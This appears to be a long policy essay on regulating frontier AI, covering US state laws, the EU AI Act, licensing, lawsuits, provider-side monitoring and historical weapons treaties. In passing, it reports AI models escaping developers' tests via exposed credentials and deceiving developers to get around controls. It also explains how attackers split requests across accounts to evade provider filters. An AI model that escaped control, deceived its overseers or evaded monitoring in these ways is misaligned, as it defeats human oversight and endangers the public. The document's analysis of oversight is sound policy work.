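Three American states have passed frontier AI laws, which follow the same template according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on January 1, 2027. All three use training compute to define the models they cover and put the heaviest duties on the largest developers.

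None of these states requires a company to get permission before it trains a model. DLA Piper (2026) observes that their legislators chose transparency and reporting over substantive limits on development. The EU's AI Act goes slightly further. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the compute threshold, and it can learn this before training ends.

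The rules on holding model weights are weak. California's SB 53 (text in GovBuddy's *SB 53*) requires a large developer to publish a framework that covers how it secures unreleased weights. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) lists the same duty in Illinois. But California counts the theft of weights as a reportable "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or injury, so a developer would not have to report that a foreign agency had copied a model and only studied it. American biological laboratories, by contrast, must report the theft or loss of a listed agent whether or not it hurts anyone. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Report to Congress* (2021) is one of the yearly summaries of these reports.

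SB 53 does cover developers' internal use of their models. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from this use. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could, in a single incident, kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

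In California, a developer releasing a model must publish a report on its intended uses, and large developers must add summaries of their risk assessments. They can redact trade secrets and security details. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) contrasts this with the EU, where similar disclosures go directly to regulators. California's approach lets outside researchers look for errors, while the EU's gives companies less reason to leave out sensitive facts.

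The attack on Hugging Face, the best-known escape of an AI model so far, may not have been reportable under California's incident rules, which are part of the main American law on the subject. It injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage. The only remaining category of reportable incident covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to produce such behaviour and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Lawyers could argue either way about whether the attack fits that category.

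SB 53 also protects some whistleblowers. If employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents report a serious danger or a breach of the law to the authorities, the company may not punish them for it. If such a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, legislators removed contractors from the protection. Contractors often build and maintain data centres, so they might be the first to notice a hidden cluster.

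### What officials can check for themselves

Under SB 53, officials mostly receive documents. The act does not authorise the Office of Emergency Services to enter a data centre or test a model. It bans misleading public statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were made in good faith and on reasonable grounds. California's Attorney General can sue, and can use general powers to subpoena records, but needs some reason to start an investigation.

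A company also writes the framework that the state holds it to. If the company promises in its framework that two executives will approve every internal use of a new model, California can fine it for skipping the approval. If the company promises only to "consider appropriate safeguards", almost nothing it does would break that promise.

From January 1, 2028, Illinois will also require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to examine whether they have followed their frameworks. According to Carahsoft, a software vendor, the auditor can have no financial interest in the developer, and a summary and redacted report must be published within 30 days. California and New York do not require such audits (Cooley, 2026). An auditor could check a developer's claim about who can copy the weights against the company's access logs, which readers of a published framework cannot do.

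The auditor tests whether a developer follows its own framework, so a developer with an undemanding framework can pass easily. The developer also chooses and pays the auditor, as Enron did with Arthur Andersen, which approved its misleading accounts. A developer could complete four 90-day training runs between audits. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the field had only about a year and a half from the law's passage to build the necessary expertise.

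The European Commission has the strongest powers of any of these authorities. Since August 2, 2026, it can demand documents, evaluate a general-purpose model itself, and restrict the model's access to the market, according to The Next Web's article that month, *The EU can now inspect AI models*. The Act lets its evaluators request access to the model through an online interface or other technical means, including the source code. Officials can therefore test a company's claims themselves. However, they can only test models they know about, and it is unclear how far the research exemption covers a model that never goes on sale.

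| | Incident reports | Outside check | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| **California** | 15 days | None required | $1 million per violation |
| **New York** | 72 hours | None required | $1 million for a first violation |
| **Illinois** | 72 hours | Yearly audit from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| **EU** | Without undue delay | Evaluation by the Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

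The New York figures come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and the Illinois penalties from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). California's legislators originally proposed penalties of up to $10 million.

Suppose a company with $20 billion in annual revenue could gain $100 million by skipping a safety step. Even if California were certain to catch it, a single $1 million fine would leave it $99 million ahead. The maximum EU fine would be $600 million, so a 17% chance of being caught and fined in full would cancel the expected gain. Bad publicity and private lawsuits would add to the company's losses in either place, but California's fines alone are too small to deter a large developer.

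### Washington and the states

Congress has not passed a comprehensive AI law. In *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, Bullis (2026) reported in September that members had introduced dozens of bills. A 269-page House draft from June, by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, has the most detailed plan for audits. It would require leading developers to be audited twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

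In exchange, the draft would pre-empt, or override, state laws on AI development for three years (GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026)). House Democrats rejected it within hours, and a safety group complained that it did too little about advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Two federal audits a year would be better for verification than what the states have now, but three years is a long time to stop states from updating their compute thresholds.

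California's SB 53 and Illinois's SB 315 both leave room for a federal standard. SB 53 gives way wherever federal law pre-empts it, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that Illinois will accept compliance with federal rules at least as strict as its own. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive but thinks a federal standard has become possible.

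Federal officials can already investigate AI companies without a special AI law. In October the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, reportedly sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal demands for documents about safety incidents, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). The companies can contest these demands in court but can't ignore them, whereas a state can ignore questions about its yearly biological weapons report.

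### The lawsuit to stop frontier development

On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want a judge to bar the companies from developing or deploying more capable systems, and to bar AI systems from directing research into such systems, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026).

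No statute forbids training a frontier model, so the groups rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful or unfair business practices and lets courts order a business to stop them. The groups argue that frontier development is a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with public health or with people's use of their property. They name five practices, including recursive self-improvement and deploying systems that can escape their developers' control.

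Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists incidents from the previous months, such as unauthorised access to an Australian government health database and a false report to the Philadelphia police. It also quotes the companies' leaders on the danger. Private plaintiffs can sue under this law only if they have lost money or property. Swenson reports in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) that the groups say they had to divert resources from other work.

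Past nuisance cases support both sides. In 2017, a California appeals court held paint companies liable for promoting lead paint for homes when they knew it was dangerous. In 2021, Oklahoma's highest court refused to extend public nuisance law to opioid marketing. The AI plaintiffs can cite real incidents, but those did limited damage, and a judge may hesitate to stop an industry over a catastrophe that hasn't happened. A judge who agreed with them would still have to define "more capable", which raises the same difficulties as a capability rule.

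The case could help outsiders learn about development even if the groups lose. If the court doesn't dismiss it early, the groups can demand internal documents and question employees under oath. An order to stop would also be easier to enforce than a treaty, because a court can appoint a monitor and punish disobedience as contempt.

States have made similar requests. In September, Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. An OpenAI spokesperson then said the company had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). California, New York and Illinois have no routine way to check whether a company has paused training.

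Bot Mutiny describes a separate lawsuit with the opposite complaint, which accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division of illegally agreeing to slow down. A company that restrains itself alone may lose ground to its rivals, but coordinating with them risks an antitrust case. A government rule would avoid both problems.

### What a licence to train would add

A licensing rule would make it illegal to start a large training run without permission. The developer would first tell a regulator how much compute it planned to use, where the chips were, how it would guard the weights, and when it would pause training to test the model. It would also have to accept inspections. Officials would then know about a lawful run before it began, which matters because a run may last only three months.

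A licence requirement would also make violations easier to prove. An inspector who found an unlicensed training run above the threshold would not have to show that the model was dangerous or that the developer meant harm, just as prosecutors don't have to prove why somebody kept an unregistered pathogen. Cloud companies could refuse to rent large clusters to customers without a licence, much as registered laboratories can send biological agents only to approved recipients. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that governments can constrain frontier development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit.

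California considered a weaker version in 2024. An early draft of *SB 1047* would have created a Frontier Model Division to review developers' yearly certifications. Legislators dropped the division before passing the bill, which Governor Newsom then vetoed.

Opponents of licensing object to its cost, but the cost looks bearable for the largest developers if the regulator has a firm deadline for decisions. A training run of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million chip-hours, or roughly $140 million at an assumed $2 an hour. An application that cost $5 million to prepare would add less than 4%. Delay could cost far more, because leaving 30,000 chips idle for a 60-day review would waste about $86 million. But the developer could use the chips for other work during the review, and the regulator could review the plan while the data centre was still being built.

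Licensing might be harder on challengers than on established companies, which can afford lawyers and have time to get to know the regulator. A licence may therefore protect established companies from competition. Some critics suspected this motive when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, recommended licensing to the Senate in 2023. Supporters reply that a high compute threshold exempts start-ups. That is a good answer now, but it gets weaker each time the regulator lowers the threshold to keep up with more efficient training. Fees that rise with revenue would help smaller companies with the expense, but they would still have to wait for a licence.

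The objection that regulators know less than the companies seems harder to answer. An official who can't judge a safety plan may approve everything, which gives the public false comfort, or reject harmless work. Regulators may also hand the judgement back to the industry. American aviation officials let Boeing's own employees certify much of the 737 MAX, and two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

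Governments can hire specialists and make applicants pay for independent tests, but the companies will usually know their own models best. A modest licence would depend less on expert judgement. The regulator could require an accurate declaration, tamper-evident logs, secure storage of the weights and access for inspectors, and leave a separate process to decide whether a model is too dangerous. Such a licence would do little to stop a dangerous run that was properly documented, but it would give officials the records they need to notice a hidden run at a declared site, and the power to stop a developer that refused to show those records.

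### When the developer is the state

All of this assumes that the government wants to find the violation. Article IV bound the Soviet Union too, but the police there worked for the same leaders who had approved the secret weapons programme. Iraq's government also ran its own weapons programme, so domestic criminal law was no obstacle.

Democracies also find it hard to police themselves. The CDC and the Department of Agriculture own laboratories that the Select Agent Program oversees. They have agreed to lead inspections of each other's sites. But in 2017 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, objected that the programme was still not independent of all the laboratories it inspects. The FBI concluded that a scientist at the army's biodefence institute sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. He died before prosecutors could charge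 him.

The AI laws contain exceptions for state projects. SB 53 excludes "lawful activity of the federal government" from its definition of catastrophic risk, and it does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract. The EU's AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A government could therefore license and audit every private developer on its territory while training a dangerous model in a military data centre, and foreign governments would have to rely on its assurance that it was not doing so.

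## Policing use: what it catches and what it misses

A government that can't see into a foreign military data centre can still defend itself against harm from AI models. It can punish people who misuse them, expect providers to watch for misuse, and make the likely targets harder to attack. None of this requires knowing who trained a model or where its weights are, which is one reason many people would rather regulate use than development.

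### The case for regulating use

Narayanan and Kapoor gave the fullest version of the argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. One of their examples is phishing, in which an attacker sends a message that tricks an employee into giving away a password. The attacker might use AI to search social media profiles for personal details and write a persuasive email. Marketers and recruiters do the same things every day. The harm comes from how the attacker combines the tasks, and a model asked only to write the email has no information about the others. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore compare building a model that nobody can misuse to building a computer that nobody can misuse.

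The defences that work against phishing are mail filters, browsers that block malicious sites, secure operating systems and staff training. They work equally well whether the email came from an American model, a Chinese model or a person.

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect limits on development to fail. The methods for building capable models are widely known, the cost is small for a government, and training keeps getting cheaper, so enforcement would need more and more surveillance. Licences and bans on published weights would also leave a few companies in control. If most software relied on one company's model, a single flaw could expose all of it, as worms in the 2000s spread through computers that all ran Microsoft Windows. Only that company's staff would have the access needed to study the model's safety properly.

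Their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute gives two historical examples. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, the first draft of a Senate bill would have made it a crime to distribute bomb-making information online. The version that passed covered only people who knowingly helped a crime. The American government also restricted exports of encryption software because criminals could use it, then gave up, and encryption now protects online banking. In both cases, a rule on the tool would have blocked much lawful activity.

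Newsom (2024) raised a related objection when he vetoed SB 1047, the California bill on very large models. He disagreed mainly with how the bill chose which models to regulate. He thought a threshold based on size could create "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also faulted the bill for ignoring whether a system was deployed in a high-risk setting. But he agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and a year later he signed SB 53.

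*A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime for AI*, from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, calls regulating development "a bank shot", an indirect way to prevent harm, whereas a law against fraud targets fraud directly. It proposes that courts presume users are liable for illegal acts they carry out with a general-purpose model, unless the developer was clearly at fault. Start-ups would then avoid the cost of audits and risk assessments. Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI start-ups, so it would profit from such rules, but that doesn't make its argument wrong.

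The firm also concedes that rules on use become "paper tigers" without well-funded enforcers, and that verifying developers' compliance is easier than prosecuting harmful conduct. A separate plan, a16z's *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*, puts punishing harmful uses first but also calls for a national standard on model transparency. Narayanan and Kapoor make an exception for transparency too. Many people on both sides would therefore let officials learn about development, but they disagree about whether officials should be able to stop it.

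### How a provider polices its customers

A company that runs its model as an online service can check customers when they sign up by asking for payment details, proof of identity or evidence that a business is real. It can then give different customers different levels of access, for example by letting a verified security team, but not an anonymous user, ask the model to attack a test network. Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, was an extreme form of this.

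The company can also run filters, usually smaller AI models that score each request and answer for signs of danger. They check answers as well because a disguised request may still produce recognisable instructions for a weapon. If the score is too high, the service can refuse the request or pass it to a weaker model, as Claude Fable 5 does. The company can also monitor accounts for patterns across many requests, and staff can suspend an account, warn the victims or call the police.

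Monitoring matters because it is hard to judge a user from a single request. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a service has 10 million accounts, each making 200 requests a month. Its filter wrongly flags 0.1% of ordinary requests and flags only 10% of an attacker's, because the attacker splits the work into innocent-looking pieces. If the company suspended every flagged account, it would lose about 1.8 million innocent customers. If it investigated only accounts with five or more flags, it would look into about 20 innocent ones and almost certainly catch the attacker.

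But an attacker who spread the same 200 requests over 40 accounts would make only five from each and almost certainly escape detection. Identity checks help by making 40 accounts hard to get. The example also depends on innocent customers behaving alike, but a security researcher may set off the filter as often as a criminal does.

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations, a few of them successfully. The attackers told the model that they worked for a security firm and gave it small tasks that each looked harmless. Anthropic had noticed the activity in its records in September, banned the accounts and notified the victims. The case supports Narayanan and Kapoor's point that a model lacks context, but Anthropic had much of that context in its logs.

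This kind of policing intrudes on users' privacy. A provider has to examine the conversations of millions of people, nearly all of whom have done nothing wrong, whereas a rule on frontier training affects a handful of companies. Narayanan and Kapoor also oppose helping models judge intent by giving them more personal information about users, because that information could leak.

Attackers can avoid all of these checks in two ways. They can buy access from an illicit reseller, who opens or steals accounts and shares them among many customers, so the provider doesn't know who is asking. Or they can run a model with published weights on their own machines.

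### Incident reports and prosecution

When an attack gets through, reporting it quickly can help other possible victims block the same method. But a company may not report it if it fears that the report will become evidence against it. The guide from a16z therefore proposes legal protection for developers who promptly tell a federal agency about failures of their models. This would probably produce more reports, although victims might find it harder to learn what the developer knew.

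Prosecutors can already use ordinary laws against fraud, hacking and murder. They have to prove what somebody did, which is often simpler than proving what a model could do. But offenders can be hard to catch. The think tank Third Way estimated in 2018 that about 0.3% of reported cybercrimes in the United States led to an arrest. If that were the risk for each attack, a hacker could carry out 100 attacks and still have a 74% chance of avoiding arrest. Many hackers also live in countries that will not extradite them.

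Lawsuits do little better when the damage is large. a16z wants each defendant to pay only for its own share of the fault. Suppose an attack causes $1 billion of damage, and a court finds the hacker 90% responsible and the developer 10%. The developer would pay $100 million, but the hacker probably couldn't pay the other $900 million, so the victims would bear most of the loss.

### Defences outside the model

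Someone who wants to make a virus from its genetic sequence usually needs synthetic DNA, and commercial suppliers can screen the orders. A supplier compares each requested sequence with those of known dangerous organisms. If it finds a match, its staff check who the customer is and what the DNA is for before deciding whether to ship it. Screening works the same way whether the customer got the idea from an AI model or a textbook.

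Giordano (2025), in *Biotechnologies and the Treaty Gap*, recommends an international minimum standard that includes sequence screening, identity checks and, for high-risk orders, checks on the intended use. He presents it as a way to make misuse harder, not as a complete defence. A minimum standard matters because a buyer can look for the most careless supplier. In an FBI-approved test in 2023, researchers at MIT ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 shipped the DNA.

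AI can also weaken the screening. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers reported that AI tools could redesign toxins so that screening software failed to detect the genes for them. Developers improved the software, but it still missed about 3% of the designs most likely to work. Defences outside a model therefore depend partly on what models can do, and screeners need time to adapt to each advance.

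In cybersecurity, the equivalent defence is to find and repair flaws before attackers use them. The UK Government's *When AI leaves the lab* describes weekly sessions where officials used frontier models to search the government's own public code for unknown flaws. Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said in November 2026 that the Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, had repaired more than a thousand flaws in the previous month. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) quotes him crediting AI with making such repairs faster than ever.

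A software fix protects only those who install it, and publishing it shows attackers where the flaw was. Large technology companies can update their systems within hours, but a hospital may have old equipment that staff are afraid to switch off. In their 2026 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor say that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are at real risk. They want public money to help these institutions find their own weaknesses, but admit that governments have been slow to provide it.

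### The attacks of autumn 2026

On November 24, 2026, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks assisted by AI. Attackers were using "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that let AI agents carry out much of an attack on their own. Developers had built these programs to help organisations test their own defences. In *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, Martin (2026) quotes the agency as saying that attackers combined them with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". One framework, Artex, was reportedly used in a break-in at the European Commission in October, and the FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use Artex.

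This report offers plenty of support for regulating use. According to the NCSC, none of the weaknesses that attackers exploited were new, and the tools gave them no ability that a typical attacker lacked. The attacks were also noisy and therefore easy to detect. Good security practice could have prevented "nearly everything" the agency had seen. A limit on frontier training would have done little about attackers who used cheap models against poorly protected systems.

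People who favour regulating development can point out that the attackers bypassed the providers' checks by both available routes. The last chance to control an open model is before the developer publishes it. An attack that good practice could have prevented still harms victims who didn't follow it.

Speeding up attacks can do a lot of damage on its own. Suppose 5% of a country's 100,000 organisations have an obvious weakness. If human attackers can try 1,000 organisations a month, they will break into about 50. If AI agents can try all 100,000 in a month, they will break into 5,000. That is a hundred times as many victims, even though the kind of attack is not new and every victim could have prevented it.

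The NCSC's finding also covers only the attacks it knows about. Noisy attacks are easier to notice, so the agency may have seen a larger share of the clumsy attackers than of the skilled ones. It warned that future frameworks might be stealthier.

A week later the agency told every organisation to reconsider its risk, in a post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) explains that two AI models had solved the UK AI Security Institute's hardest hacking test, which had no deliberately planted flaw. The NCSC advised organisations to expose less of their systems to the internet and install security fixes within hours. If open models catch up within 6 to 12 months, low-skilled attackers in late 2027 may have similar abilities, and the security practice that would have stopped the attacks of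 autumn 2026 might not stop theirs.

Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2025 that AI tools for finding flaws tend to favour defenders. In September 2026, David Chismon, an NCSC official, disagreed about the short term, warning that defenders could not yet use AI as freely as attackers (Martin, *AI is set to help cyber attackers*, 2026). One likely reason is that an attacker loses little when an AI agent fails, while a defender's agent might accidentally shut down a hospital's network. The record number of repairs suggests that defenders could still gain in the long run, once users have installed those repairs.

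Ordinary security would also have helped against the models that escaped from developers' tests that summer. Martin notes that in most cases they got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials.

### What the Geneva Protocol left legal

Governments have tried banning use alone before. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 forbade the use of chemical and biological weapons in war but, as Meselson and colleagues point out, left possession legal. France, Britain and the Soviet Union joined with reservations under which the protocol bound them only towards other parties and stopped binding them towards an enemy that broke it first, so for them it became a promise not to use these weapons first.

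A government that may lawfully retaliate with a weapon has a lawful reason to keep it. Britain had been a party to the protocol since 1930, and during the Second World War it tested anthrax bombs on a Scottish island and made five million cattle cakes laced with anthrax for possible use against German livestock. An inspector who found a store of the bombs in 1943 would have had no breach to report. The United States and Japan, which did not ratify the protocol until the 1970s, also ran large programmes, and Japan used its biological weapons in China. By 1969 the American stockpile included the microbes that cause tularemia and Q fever, and fungi for destroying rice and wheat.

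The promise held best where both sides could retaliate. The main powers in Europe kept large stocks of poison gas throughout the Second World War but did not use it on the battlefield against each other. The protocol protected weaker countries much less. Italy and Iraq were both parties, but Italy used mustard gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s and Iraq used chemical weapons against Iran in the 1980s.

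A treaty that banned only AI cyberattacks would have similar gaps. Any government could train models for attack and say they were for retaliation or for testing its own defences. Its rivals could not object until it used them, and by then it would already be fully prepared.

### Proving use and finding the user

An attack is often easier to prove than a secret programme. A flask of anthrax may be meant for vaccine research, but there is no peaceful reason for sarin, a nerve agent, to be in a residential street. An attack also leaves victims, damaged buildings and chemical residues for investigators to examine.

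The UN's procedure for investigating alleged use relies on such evidence. Any member state can report an attack to the Secretary-General, who can send experts from a list that governments have nominated. The experts collect samples for outside laboratories to test, examine victims, and interview witnesses and doctors. They still need permission to reach the site.

In March 2013 Syria's government asked for an investigation of an alleged chemical attack during the civil war. Negotiations over access lasted until August. Three days after the inspectors reached Damascus, rockets carrying sarin hit the suburb of Ghouta. The inspectors got there within a week, and in less than a month they reported clear and convincing evidence that somebody had used sarin. Their mandate did not allow them to say who. The government and its opponents blamed each other. In 2015 the Security Council set up a separate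 body to assign blame. It found the Syrian government responsible for several attacks, and in 2017 Russia vetoed the body's renewal.

Identifying the attacker may not end the attacks either. UN experts confirmed in 1984 that Iran's soldiers had suffered chemical attacks, and the Security Council condemned Iraq by name in 1986. Iraq continued to use chemical weapons until 1988.

Biological attacks are harder to prove because they can look like natural disease. In 1984 members of a religious sect in Oregon put salmonella in restaurant salad bars and made 751 people ill. Officials blamed poor hygiene among food handlers until the sect's leader accused his own followers a year later. Natural events can also be mistaken for attacks. In the early 1980s the United States accused the Soviet Union of supplying toxins for use in Southeast Asia and Afghanistan. Meselson argued that the suspicious yellow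 spots on leaves were bee droppings, and he and his colleagues report that later studies, including unpublished work by the American government, discredited the evidence.

A cyberattack leaves evidence on the victim's machines, but that evidence may not identify the attackers or show whether they used an AI model. Anthropic could connect the attacks of 2025 to particular accounts only because the attackers had used its service.

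### Which harms leave time to respond

Policing use works best against harms that are numerous, small, reversible and traceable. Online fraud has most of these features. Banks and police learn something from each case that helps with the next, a bank can often refund the victim, and payments leave records. Criminals who have to repeat the offence to make a living also give police many chances to arrest them. Requiring a licence to train models would add little protection against fraud, since almost any model can write a convincing email.

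For a harm that society cannot reverse, even a very good defence may not be enough. Suppose screening and police work stop 95% of attempts to release a contagious pathogen. If there are 20 attempts in a decade, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%

If rules on development and holding kept most people from getting the most useful models, and so cut the number of attempts to five, the chance would fall to about 23%. These figures are invented, but they show why such rules can help even if they stop only some attackers.

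The threat of punishment also does little to deter someone who expects to die in the attack, and catching the person who released a pathogen would not stop it from spreading.

Cyberattacks fall on both sides of this line. An attacker could use the same model and the same software flaw to steal a shop's customer list or to shut down the emergency departments of fifty hospitals on the same night. The shop can recover even if the police take months to find the thief, but patients at the hospitals could die before anyone knew which model the attacker had used.
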